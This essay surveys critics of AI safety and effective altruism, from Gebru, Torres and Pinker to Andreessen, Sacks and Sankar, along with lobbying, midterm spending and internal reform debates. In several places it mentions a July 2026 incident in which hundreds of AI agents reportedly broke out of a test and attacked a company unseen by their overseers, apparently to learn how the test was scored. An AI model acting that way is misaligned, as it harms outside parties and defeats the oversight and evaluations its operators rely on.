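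Elmore replies that people on a speeding train with no brakes should stop it before they discuss where to go. Dario Amodei has moved some way towards her position. In September 2026, when his company, Anthropic, had been building AI models for about five years, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, adding that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months.

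This criticism is hard to reconcile with the one about advertising. If AI can't do much, the founders wasted their money on it but did not endanger the world. Gebru can consistently say that they sped up an industry that does other kinds of harm, or that they are hypocrites. She can't also use Elmore's accusation, because it depends on the danger being real.

### Torres and the Anthropic share sale

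In September 2026 Torres extended the argument from the companies' founding to their profits. Torres predicted that Anthropic's initial public offering would send "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism, and gave reasons to fear this.

Some of those reasons are facts. MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and encouraged him to earn a fortune to give away. Bankman-Fried later worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. The centre's parent organisation bought a mansion in Oxfordshire, which Torres says cost $18.5 million.

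Other parts are inference, such as Torres's claim that the movement bought the house in the hope of recruiting the next Bankman-Fried. The evidence is a New Yorker journalist's summary of how effective altruists might justify such spending, and that summary mentions "thousands of dollars", not millions. Torres also reports that MacAskill had a budget of $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*. The source, a whistleblower at a public relations firm who spoke to Torres and the Washington Post, described the figure as a ceiling, so MacAskill may have spent much less.

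The forecast of billions is also an inference. It assumes that the flotation will happen, and in early November Gebru was still calling it "impending". It also assumes that people sympathetic to EA own a large part of the company, and that they will sell their shares and give the proceeds to the movement's causes instead of keeping them or giving them to other causes. A company that floats in the United States has to name its largest shareholders, so outsiders will be able to check who they are, but not what they plan to do with the money.

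If the money does arrive, it will create a conflict of interest whether or not EA is a cult. Suppose a non-profit tests Anthropic's models for dangerous behaviour and gets most of its budget from people who grew rich on Anthropic shares. Its staff may be honest, but a harsh report would make their donors poorer.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

The claim that these warnings serve as advertising reflects a doubt about whether language models work as well as their makers say. If they are much weaker, a warning that they could take over the world is both a false alarm and false advertising. Much of this doubt goes back to the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google.

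*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* claimed in 2021 that when language models do well on tests of comprehension, "no actual language understanding is taking place". Part of its evidence came from experiments on tests whose wording gave clues to the answers. For example, if the right answers contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a program can score well by looking for "not" without following the question. When researchers removed such clues from real tests, the apparent understanding disappeared.

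The rest of the evidence was theoretical. The argument was that language pairs forms, such as the spelling of a word, with meanings, and the models had received only the forms. On this view, their output had no "communicative intent" or model of the world behind it, and readers supplied any coherence they saw in it. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) had already made the strongest version of this claim, that a system trained only on form "cannot in principle learn meaning".

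Test results can't refute a claim about what is possible in principle, but the claim may no longer describe the systems people use. Companies now also train models on pictures, on people's ratings of their answers, and by trial and error on tasks such as writing code that has to run. There is also evidence against the claim that such systems have no model of the world. The board game Othello is far simpler than the real world, but researchers found that a small network trained only on sequences of Othello moves had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the moves the network predicted changed to suit the altered board.

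Predictions about what the models would never manage have proved less accurate. In a list of their weaknesses drafted in the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that they struggled to count letters, tell the time and follow the rules of chess, and that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which they acted without human intervention. A year later, hundreds of agents attacked a company over several days without the knowledge of the people in charge of them. The 2021 objection that models could pass comprehension tests by spotting cues such as the word "not" doesn't apply here either, because a program can't break into servers that way.

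Marcus also doubted that AI models could be scientists. In September 2026, OpenAI said that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence against his view, but by early October no independent mathematicians were known to have confirmed it.

His complaint about reliability still holds, and the July attack supports it, since a program that breaks out of its own test should not be trusted with a bank's payments. He also thought it absurd to expect all of these weaknesses to be gone within 24 to 36 months, a period that ends in the summer of 2027 at the earliest.

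Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about problems that don't depend on how capable the models become. It describes how the builders of one large training set removed every web page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so probably discarded many pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. It recommends that companies collect only as much text as they have the budget to document. A model that proves theorems can still repeat the prejudices of its training data, and outsiders can't trace those prejudices if they don't know what the data contained.

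The dispute about understanding also matters less to safety than either side sometimes assumes. Hugging Face had to repair the same damage whether or not the agents understood the messages they exchanged.

Someone can also accept that AI is very capable and still reject the warnings, so the sceptics' case doesn't depend on the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots". Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AGI may already have arrived. Yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction from AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and he blames films for the fear. The comparison is weak, because companies are spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable, while nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here.

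### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the argument about capability became a public quarrel between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. They had been on opposite sides since at least 2022, when they joined an email debate about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by its blunders and Alexander by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker complained that fears of extinction were "unmoored" from biology, psychology and the history of technology, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with some approval. He said the people who held these fears, like parts of EA and the rationalist community, had a bad habit of piling one dubious assumption on another.

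Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and replied with an open letter in the magazine Quillette. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, says he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. But he still thought stories such as the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wanted to deal with them through careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

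Pinker also objected that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on very different tests. He also recalled a spoof paper which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a person because some things are tall and others are wide, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

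Alexander makes the stronger case in this exchange. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two, and they did stop. But Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to dismiss. A model can check a proof by reasoning alone, but however clever it is, any drug it designs still has to be tested on cells, then on animals and then on people. The need for such tests could slow a superintelligence considerably, though it would offer little protection against one that only needed to break into computers.

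The tone was worse than the arguments. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira discussed whether Pinker owed anyone a debate. He also covered instrumental convergence, the theory that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid interference, even if it has no desire to dominate.

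The July attack is some evidence for that theory. If METR is right, hundreds of agents broke into a company mainly to learn how a test was scored, a motive that has little to do with a lust for power. Pinker could reply that better engineering and closer supervision would have stopped them, and he would probably be right about that case. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and wants an international agreement to slow AI down, because he doubts the engineers will be ready in time.

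## Attacks from investors and the political right, and the field's standing with governments

Pinker thinks people who warn of extinction are mistaken, but investors and officials on the American right more often accuse them of having ulterior motives. These critics describe AI safety as a well-funded ideological faction that exaggerates the danger so that it can control the technology or shut out competitors.

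### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen made this case in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, four months before his manifesto. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called the alarm over AI a "moral panic" and divided the people behind it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had used these names in 1983 to explain bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists thought drinking was sinful, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they made more money when the legal shops were closed.

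Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists are safety researchers who sincerely expect a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if the government licensed a few large AI companies and kept out start-ups and freely available models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He also suspects that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading alarm is a bootlegger posing as a Baptist. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), an episode of his firm's podcast, The a16z Show, summarizes his alternative, which is to let open markets rather than regulation shape AI.

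This theory explains how sincere people can help a cartel without anyone conspiring. It doesn't show whether they are right, since alcohol damages the liver no matter who profits from a ban. The theory also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups that regulation might burden. Anyone who discounts a researcher's warning because of a grant should also discount Andreessen's reassurance because of his investments.

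Two of Andreessen's arguments don't depend on motives. One, according to the summary in Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), is that AI doesn't want anything because it is mathematics and code, not a living thing shaped by evolution. But OpenAI's agents didn't need animal-like appetites to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Andreessen also reasonably asked what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe, and how anyone would know the danger was near. Researchers can test narrower predictions, such as whether agents will break out of an enclosure while pursuing a task, as those agents did. Because extinction can't be tested in advance, whether such incidents could lead to it remains a matter of judgement.

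Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned a similar outlook into a movement. It began in 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, and its name is a play on "effective altruism". In December 2023 Forbes revealed that one of the founders was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Followers want companies to build AGI without restrictions, and Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile. Verdon argues from physics that the universe tends towards entropy (roughly, disorder), that living things speed this up by using energy, and that civilisation should therefore use as much energy as it can. The last step doesn't follow, because the fact that something tends to happen doesn't mean we should help it happen. The movement argues more convincingly that many rival AGIs in a free market would be safer than a few under central control. Casper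 raises a similar worry about a handful of all-powerful companies.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, applied the bootlegger half of the argument to a single company, Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on "appropriate fear" that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted by 404 Media. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

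Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei published a rebuttal, quoted in Crypto News Navigator, saying that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman took Anthropic's side.

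Amodei's most useful point was that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian act on the largest models whose main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would not choose to exempt them. The wording of a bill is better evidence of regulatory capture than guesses about motives, and Sacks was wrong about who would bear the cost of this one.

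The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson argues in *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic is burning cash before a flotation and wants Washington to freeze its competitors before Meta's open models catch up. Exempting start-ups doesn't answer this argument, because a general slowdown would still favour whoever is ahead when it starts. But it would also stop the leader from selling better models just as it asks investors for money, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic would gain overall.

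In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own employees from talking about their fears. He says staff at the laboratories, especially Anthropic, feel pressure to keep quiet, and the most worried often resign to speak. This argument defends the employees better than the executives, who may discourage staff from speaking because they want to control how the company frightens people.

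### Sankar and the hidden network

Sankar (2026) published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press on 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned. He called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. According to Free Press Journal, he also cited Bankman-Fried's promise to spend his fortune protecting humanity as a warning that such talk can hide self-interest.

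Two days later Sankar told Fox News that effective altruism was "a doomsday cult" that had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, as quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). The movement didn't exist then, and he seems to be thinking of Yudkowsky's institute, a separate organisation. He also said that effective altruists were obsessed with creating a "machine god", although in his essay he accuses them of keeping the technology from the public. Both charges could be true of someone who wants to build superintelligence and control it. Holly Elmore, who wants a treaty to pause AI, suspects some shareholders in the laboratories of much the same thing.

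The comparison with Lenin is weak because most safety advocates ask elected legislatures to pass laws, and voters can remove those legislators. Sankar also has a commercial interest, since Palantir sells software to the military and wants customers to see AI as an ordinary, useful tool.

Other writers have tried to document the network. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes a "premeditated" campaign that ran from the July attack to Amodei's essay. It reports that two non-profits with ties to EA, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise a letter in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the government to slow automated AI development. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the attack, also have EA connections. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation,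 and Encode's general counsel was among the first to share his post.

Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with Sacks, adds details about funding. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A fund associated with him recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose head also shared Coxon's post within minutes. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post anything.

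Coxon evidently briefed a newspaper before he resigned, probably with help from people who knew what was coming. Campaigns of every kind work this way, and readers deserved to know it. But "premeditated" suggests that somebody planned the sequence, which began with an attack that OpenAI neither intended nor noticed. The Stanford Review also counts accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, former employers and even an old romance as evidence. These connections prove little. Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir and the Stanford Review and donated to Yudkowsky's institute, and those ties prove just as little about why Sankar wrote his essay.

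Some conservatives instead object to EA on moral grounds. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026), an essay first published in the magazine Compact, begins by claiming that your daughter's smile matters more to you than a distant stranger's, and should. It objects that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect. The Defense Department's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" appeals to the same feeling. Many philosophers agree that we owe more to our own children, but the objection hardly applies to AI safety, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill our children.

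### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

Critics on the left and right use much of the same evidence, including Moskovitz's and Tallinn's money, Bankman-Fried, and beliefs that look religious. On 17 September 2026, three days after Sankar's essay, Maréchal (2026) asked in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* why the country was betting its economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". The believers she describes think that building superintelligence as fast as possible is a moral duty. Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion* reported that Sankar called talk of doom a "fundraising shtick", which is close to Bender's claim that it is a kind of hype.

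The distraction argument has also spread to the political right. Townhall, a conservative site, tells policymakers to concentrate on fraud, deepfakes, privacy abuses and biased outputs, which are similar to the concerns of Nature's editors. But it says existing laws already cover much of this, whereas Gebru wants companies to face much stricter scrutiny.

Several factual claims can be true at once. Tallinn could have financed both Anthropic and the groups that criticise AI companies. People at a laboratory could sincerely believe in the danger while their employer profits from looking responsible. EA donors could have helped start the industry a decade ago and be obstructing it now, in which case Gebru would be right about the early years and Sacks about 2026.

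The two sides can't both be right that safety advocates as a whole serve the industry and that they threaten it, because a particular law either costs the companies more than it earns them or it doesn't. The companies themselves disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, the largest political fund on the industry's side, gets much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Andreessen Horowitz, while Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, that wants stricter rules. The industry therefore has no single view of AI safety that the field could serve.

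Some people on the left now accept that a warning can be both self-interested and true. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said the public can't trust "self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say AI is dangerous, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. She wants strict regulation to address both existing and future harm.

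### Fellows in Congress and the renamed institutes

The charge that donors had bought influence over government reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that these fellows would lead lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that might suit OpenAI and Anthropic. He later reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

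Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its funders did not direct the fellows. Outsiders have also paid for congressional fellows for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a programme since 1973, because Congress has few technical staff of its own. But even a normal arrangement can give donors influence if the programme selects fellows who already share their concerns, even if nobody directs them afterwards. To find out whether the fellowships made a difference, someone would have to compare the bills and hearings of offices that had Horizon fellows with those of similar offices that did not.

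The reporting had some effect on officials. In December 2023 leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an American AI safety institute. They complained that much AI safety research fell short of scientific standards and asked how the agency would choose whom to fund. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some of the agency's staff were threatening to resign if it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher they associated with EA. The government appointed him the following month anyway. He had invented a widely used method of training language models on people's preferences, and the government evidently gave his expertise more weight than his association with EA.

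In 2025 both Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but the new centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical threats.

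Neither government blamed effective altruists, and both had other reasons for the changes, including a wish to attract investment. The changes show that "safety" had become an awkward word, at least in Washington. They did much less damage to the research, since officials kept most of the work on catastrophic misuse under another name. Britain explicitly dropped the study of bias, which AI ethics scholars care about and many on the right dismiss as "woke". The renaming therefore hurt Gebru's side more than the people it accuses of distracting governments.

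Officials used the effective altruism label against Anthropic. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts that on 27 February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, took action against the company and declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, and Anthropic went to court. The quarrel was about contract terms, and Hegseth might well have punished any supplier who refused them, but by using the label he could present the two restrictions as the demands of a strange ideology.

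### September 2026 in Washington

The events of September 2026 tested the field's standing more severely than any before. Coxon resigned on the 8th. On the 12th Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him in varying terms. Trump called demands for regulation "treasonous" the next day, and on the 14th he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, comparing it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes him repeating this over speakerphone to thousands of technology executives, after the head of Nvidia took his call during an interview. Sacks and his fellow podcasters had already suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election.

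Attacks on EA probably didn't cause Trump's reaction. Basu notes that the administration had long opposed AI regulation, and that a race with China, a booming stock market and a building programme suited Trump's instincts. In the posts that Truthout quotes, Trump doesn't blame philosophers, and he compares the warnings to his old grievances. Sacks and Sankar told officials a story about who was behind the warnings, but Trump already had reasons to reject those warnings.

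Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that by "hoax" the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Someone can agree with Johnson that survival is likely and still be alarmed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning and put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Amuse on X. The disagreement is over whether that figure is at all credible and whether a chance of that size would justify slowing down.

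Members of Congress who were frightened by the warnings sought out people in the field, even though critics had called it a cult for five years. Nate Soares, who heads Yudkowsky's institute, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a meeting with one representative that month, during which about six members came by, "frantically asking a bunch of questions". Salon's *Hoax* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist was seeing members of both parties, and that Bernie Sanders was about to hold an event with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to support keeping AI under human control.

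On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and the accord included part of his proposal in a weaker form.

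Safety advocates didn't get a law, even with the heads of the main laboratories speaking up for a slower pace, and the companies were left to police themselves. This suggests the advocates were less powerful than Sankar's phrase "unseen force" implies. The companies' agreement probably mattered more than the researchers' reputation, because Trump could hardly dismiss executives whose factories and data centres he was celebrating. The advocates therefore depended on people who can change their minds when a competitor gets ahead.

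### Money and labels in the midterms

Meanwhile, the industry had prepared to punish its opponents in the November elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). That is far more than the grants that Sacks's defenders found sinister, though the safety side also had a super PAC network and money from Anthropic.

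Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Citing an analysis by The Intercept, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two rival networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts Leading the Future's share of the Bores money at $8 million. If the two counts are compatible, his allies outspent his opponents. He still lost in June, and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

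The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One said a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". If the strategists had expected effective altruism to repel voters, they would presumably have mentioned it in these advertisements.

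Some opponents mocked safety advocates online. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes reporting by Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston that linked Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit arm, to an X account called "Doomers are dumb". They also linked it to "John Doomer", an account that posed as a safety advocate and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If they are right, someone paid to argue against safety advocates was also inventing a violent one, which would make the field look dangerous in a way that arguments about Bostrom could not.

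By the general election, Leading the Future had become cautious. Only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. The largest sum, $4.8 million, was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million in September.

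These defeats don't show that voters had embraced AI safety. Democrats won nearly all the close races, and UA.News reports that several Republicans backed by Anthropic's side lost too. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute much of the anger to data centres and the industry's donors. The winners also promised to protect jobs as well as lives.

Safety advocates are also uneasy partners for the politicians who benefited. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a sitting Democrat, defeat a progressive challenger. Progressives in the new Congress who remember that race may be as suspicious of Anthropic's money as Sacks is.

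## How researchers and organisations answered their critics

Longtermists and AI safety researchers have rebutted their critics, ignored them, questioned their good faith, paid them and occasionally worked with them. Both a critic's tone and what the critic asked for affected the response. Organisations were more willing to correct a calculation than to share control of their money.

Belfield's 2021 reply to Torres was useful because he accepted several criticisms before disputing the rest. Cremer and Kemp, who worked inside the field, published a critique the same year and got a more confused response.

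### "Democratising Risk"

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), then at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk respectively, called the study of global catastrophes vital but argued that its methods were not yet fit for purpose. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. They found it in Bostrom's early papers and, to varying degrees, in nearly every well-known book on existential risk since.

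Cremer and Kemp's main objection was that this approach builds an unusual moral view into what looks like neutral risk analysis. Under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major inventions are both existential catastrophes. They doubted that many people would put these in the same category. They cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only some of those. They granted that an unpopular view may be correct, but thought it risky to rely solely on one when the resulting policies would affect everyone.

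They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the question of how bad that would be. They also wanted the field to borrow methods from other risk research, recruit a wider range of people and let citizens deliberate about its policy recommendations.

The paper also listed the field's funders. Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute more than $14 million, and Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for Vox, Cremer recalls that some effective altruists urged them not to publish the paper because it might cost the movement donations and the two institutes might even disappear. She and Kemp spent months defending it. Some readers disliked the word "elitist", and others complained that the paper wasn't "loving enough".

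Cremer doesn't name the people who urged her not to publish, or say that any donor threatened her. Their advice may have been a sincere guess about what donors would do, but such a guess can discourage criticism even if donors say nothing. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022), Kemp said that researchers had to speak the funders' language to advance, and that the funders might be selecting for agreement unconsciously.

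*The good delusion* (2022), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that many disillusioned effective altruists also feared losing grants or jobs and so would not give their names. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that the community would retaliate. Both claims are hard to check because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty, not because donors had abandoned it.

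Effective altruists left 253 comments on the paper. In February 2022 Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for reforms. She wanted leaders to report conflicts of interest, reward people who disagreed with them, encourage whistleblowers and let a wider group control grants democratically. Her written list separated the ideas she thought ready to implement from those that needed more research. MacAskill told her that opinion among the leaders was quite diverse. By her account, they adopted none of her suggestions.

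The proposal about grants did get a rebuttal, in a forum post called "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast that interviewed Cremer and Kemp, links to it. The objection in the post's title is strong, because if members could outvote Moskovitz on how to spend his fortune, he could give it to something else. But this is no reason to reject the proposals about conflicts of interest and whistleblowers, which would have left donors free to spend as they liked.

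The scoring system that took off points for an average IQ was a Centre for Effective Altruism draft that someone leaked to Cremer in 2019. It also gave low scores to applicants working on global poverty or climate change, and the highest scores to those working on AI or for the movement's own organisations. When Cremer confronted the person responsible, he said that he had dropped the scheme and agreed that the community should hear about it, but according to Cremer nobody ever told them. The draft named real people as test cases, which set it apart from the bad drafts that organisations routinely discard without an announcement.

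### Torres's good faith

Cremer and Torres made some of the same complaints, but many effective altruists treated Cremer as a colleague worth keeping and Torres as an enemy. When Griffes (2023) shared Cremer's Vox essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user JWS said it raised "very legitimate concerns", despite "a few potshots", and hoped Cremer would not give up on the community.

Torres also got a hearing there at first, when they discussed their mini-book with readers in 2021. But Torres's charges about genocide and white supremacy were much more serious than anything Cremer had said, and Torres had cut quotations in misleading ways, which gave defenders specific errors to point to.

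Torres also ascribed motives in the Salon essay *Selling longtermism* (2022), which describes the press coverage of MacAskill's book as "Phase Two" of a campaign. The essay says longtermists had first spread their influence "behind the scenes" and were now "working overtime to sell longtermism to the broader public". The book did have an expensive publicity campaign, and Cremer objected to it as well. But authors normally publicise their books, and someone who had recommended this one because they liked it could reasonably resent the description.

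The two critics also wanted different things. Cremer brought MacAskill a list of reforms, thought it was a mistake to dismiss EA as a cult, and did not blame longtermism for the FTX disaster. Torres calls EA a cult and wants people to reject it. The movement's leaders could have negotiated with Cremer, but they had little to offer Torres short of shutting the movement down.

Torres answers the charge of misrepresentation by arguing that longtermists themselves mislead the public by defining longtermism too mildly. If Torres is right that longtermism could be used to excuse an atrocity, a hostile tone is understandable.

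Hostility is different from bad faith, and nothing in these exchanges shows that Torres doesn't believe what they write. The shortened quotations are a good reason to look up the originals, but not to ignore the arguments, several of which Belfield accepted.

### Paying for criticism

In June 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism offered prizes for criticism of the effective altruism movement. *Announcing a contest* described a $100,000 prize fund, with top prizes of $20,000 and a deadline of 1 September. The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

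The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two entries. He rebuilt GiveWell's model of how much good its charities do and criticised it for lacking an uncertainty analysis. The judges admired the work but weren't sure it should change GiveWell's recommendations. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for examining a standard forecast of when AI would reach human abilities, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for a new approach to population ethics.

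Thorstad won $1,000 for arguing that people who think existential risk is very high should put less value on reducing it. The judges also gave $1,000 to a reader for the quality of their reply to him.

Mowshowitz had doubted the contest from the start. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he praised the organisers for soliciting and paying for criticism, but told readers to ask which criticisms the announcement suggested the organisers would and would not reward. After the results, others complained that most winners had not criticised effective altruism itself. The list of winners largely supports this complaint, since the biggest prizes mostly went to people who helped effective altruists do better what they were already doing. This was partly by design, because the organisers had asked entrants to point out errors in existing work.

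Still, the judges gave $5,000 to a long list of failings at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was running the contest. They gave another $5,000 to Michael Nielsen, who described a habit he called "EA judo". Effective altruists answer a criticism of the movement by saying it shows how to do even more good, which makes the movement look stronger, and awarding Nielsen a prize was arguably an example of this.

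Cremer wrote that effective altruists had congratulated themselves on the contest while leaving alone everything that could have made a difference. None of the ten largest awards went to an entry about the movement's dependence on Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed soon after the judges announced the winners. One judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but said that most entrants repeated old ones, some dating from 2011. This may be because the critics hadn't read the earlier replies, or because the organisations hadn't fixed the problems.

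### What each field says about the other

Relations between AI safety and AI ethics have been worse than the contest between them might suggest. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected each side's complaints but warned that both camps are partly caricatures.

People in AI ethics complain that safety researchers:

- put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence and exaggerate what AI can do;
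- come mostly from a few elite universities and similar backgrounds, so they overlook harms to other people;
- dismiss work on discrimination as "pet issues" or a quarrel about status;
- recruit students and place allies in government more effectively, leaving less attention for present harms.

People in AI safety complain that ethics scholars:

- rule out uncontrollable AI without a sound argument;
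- use insults such as "spicy autocorrect" (for language models) in place of reasons;
- treat everyone who worries about extinction as a follower of a corrupt ideology;
- work on problems that won't matter if AI kills everyone, like people rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic.

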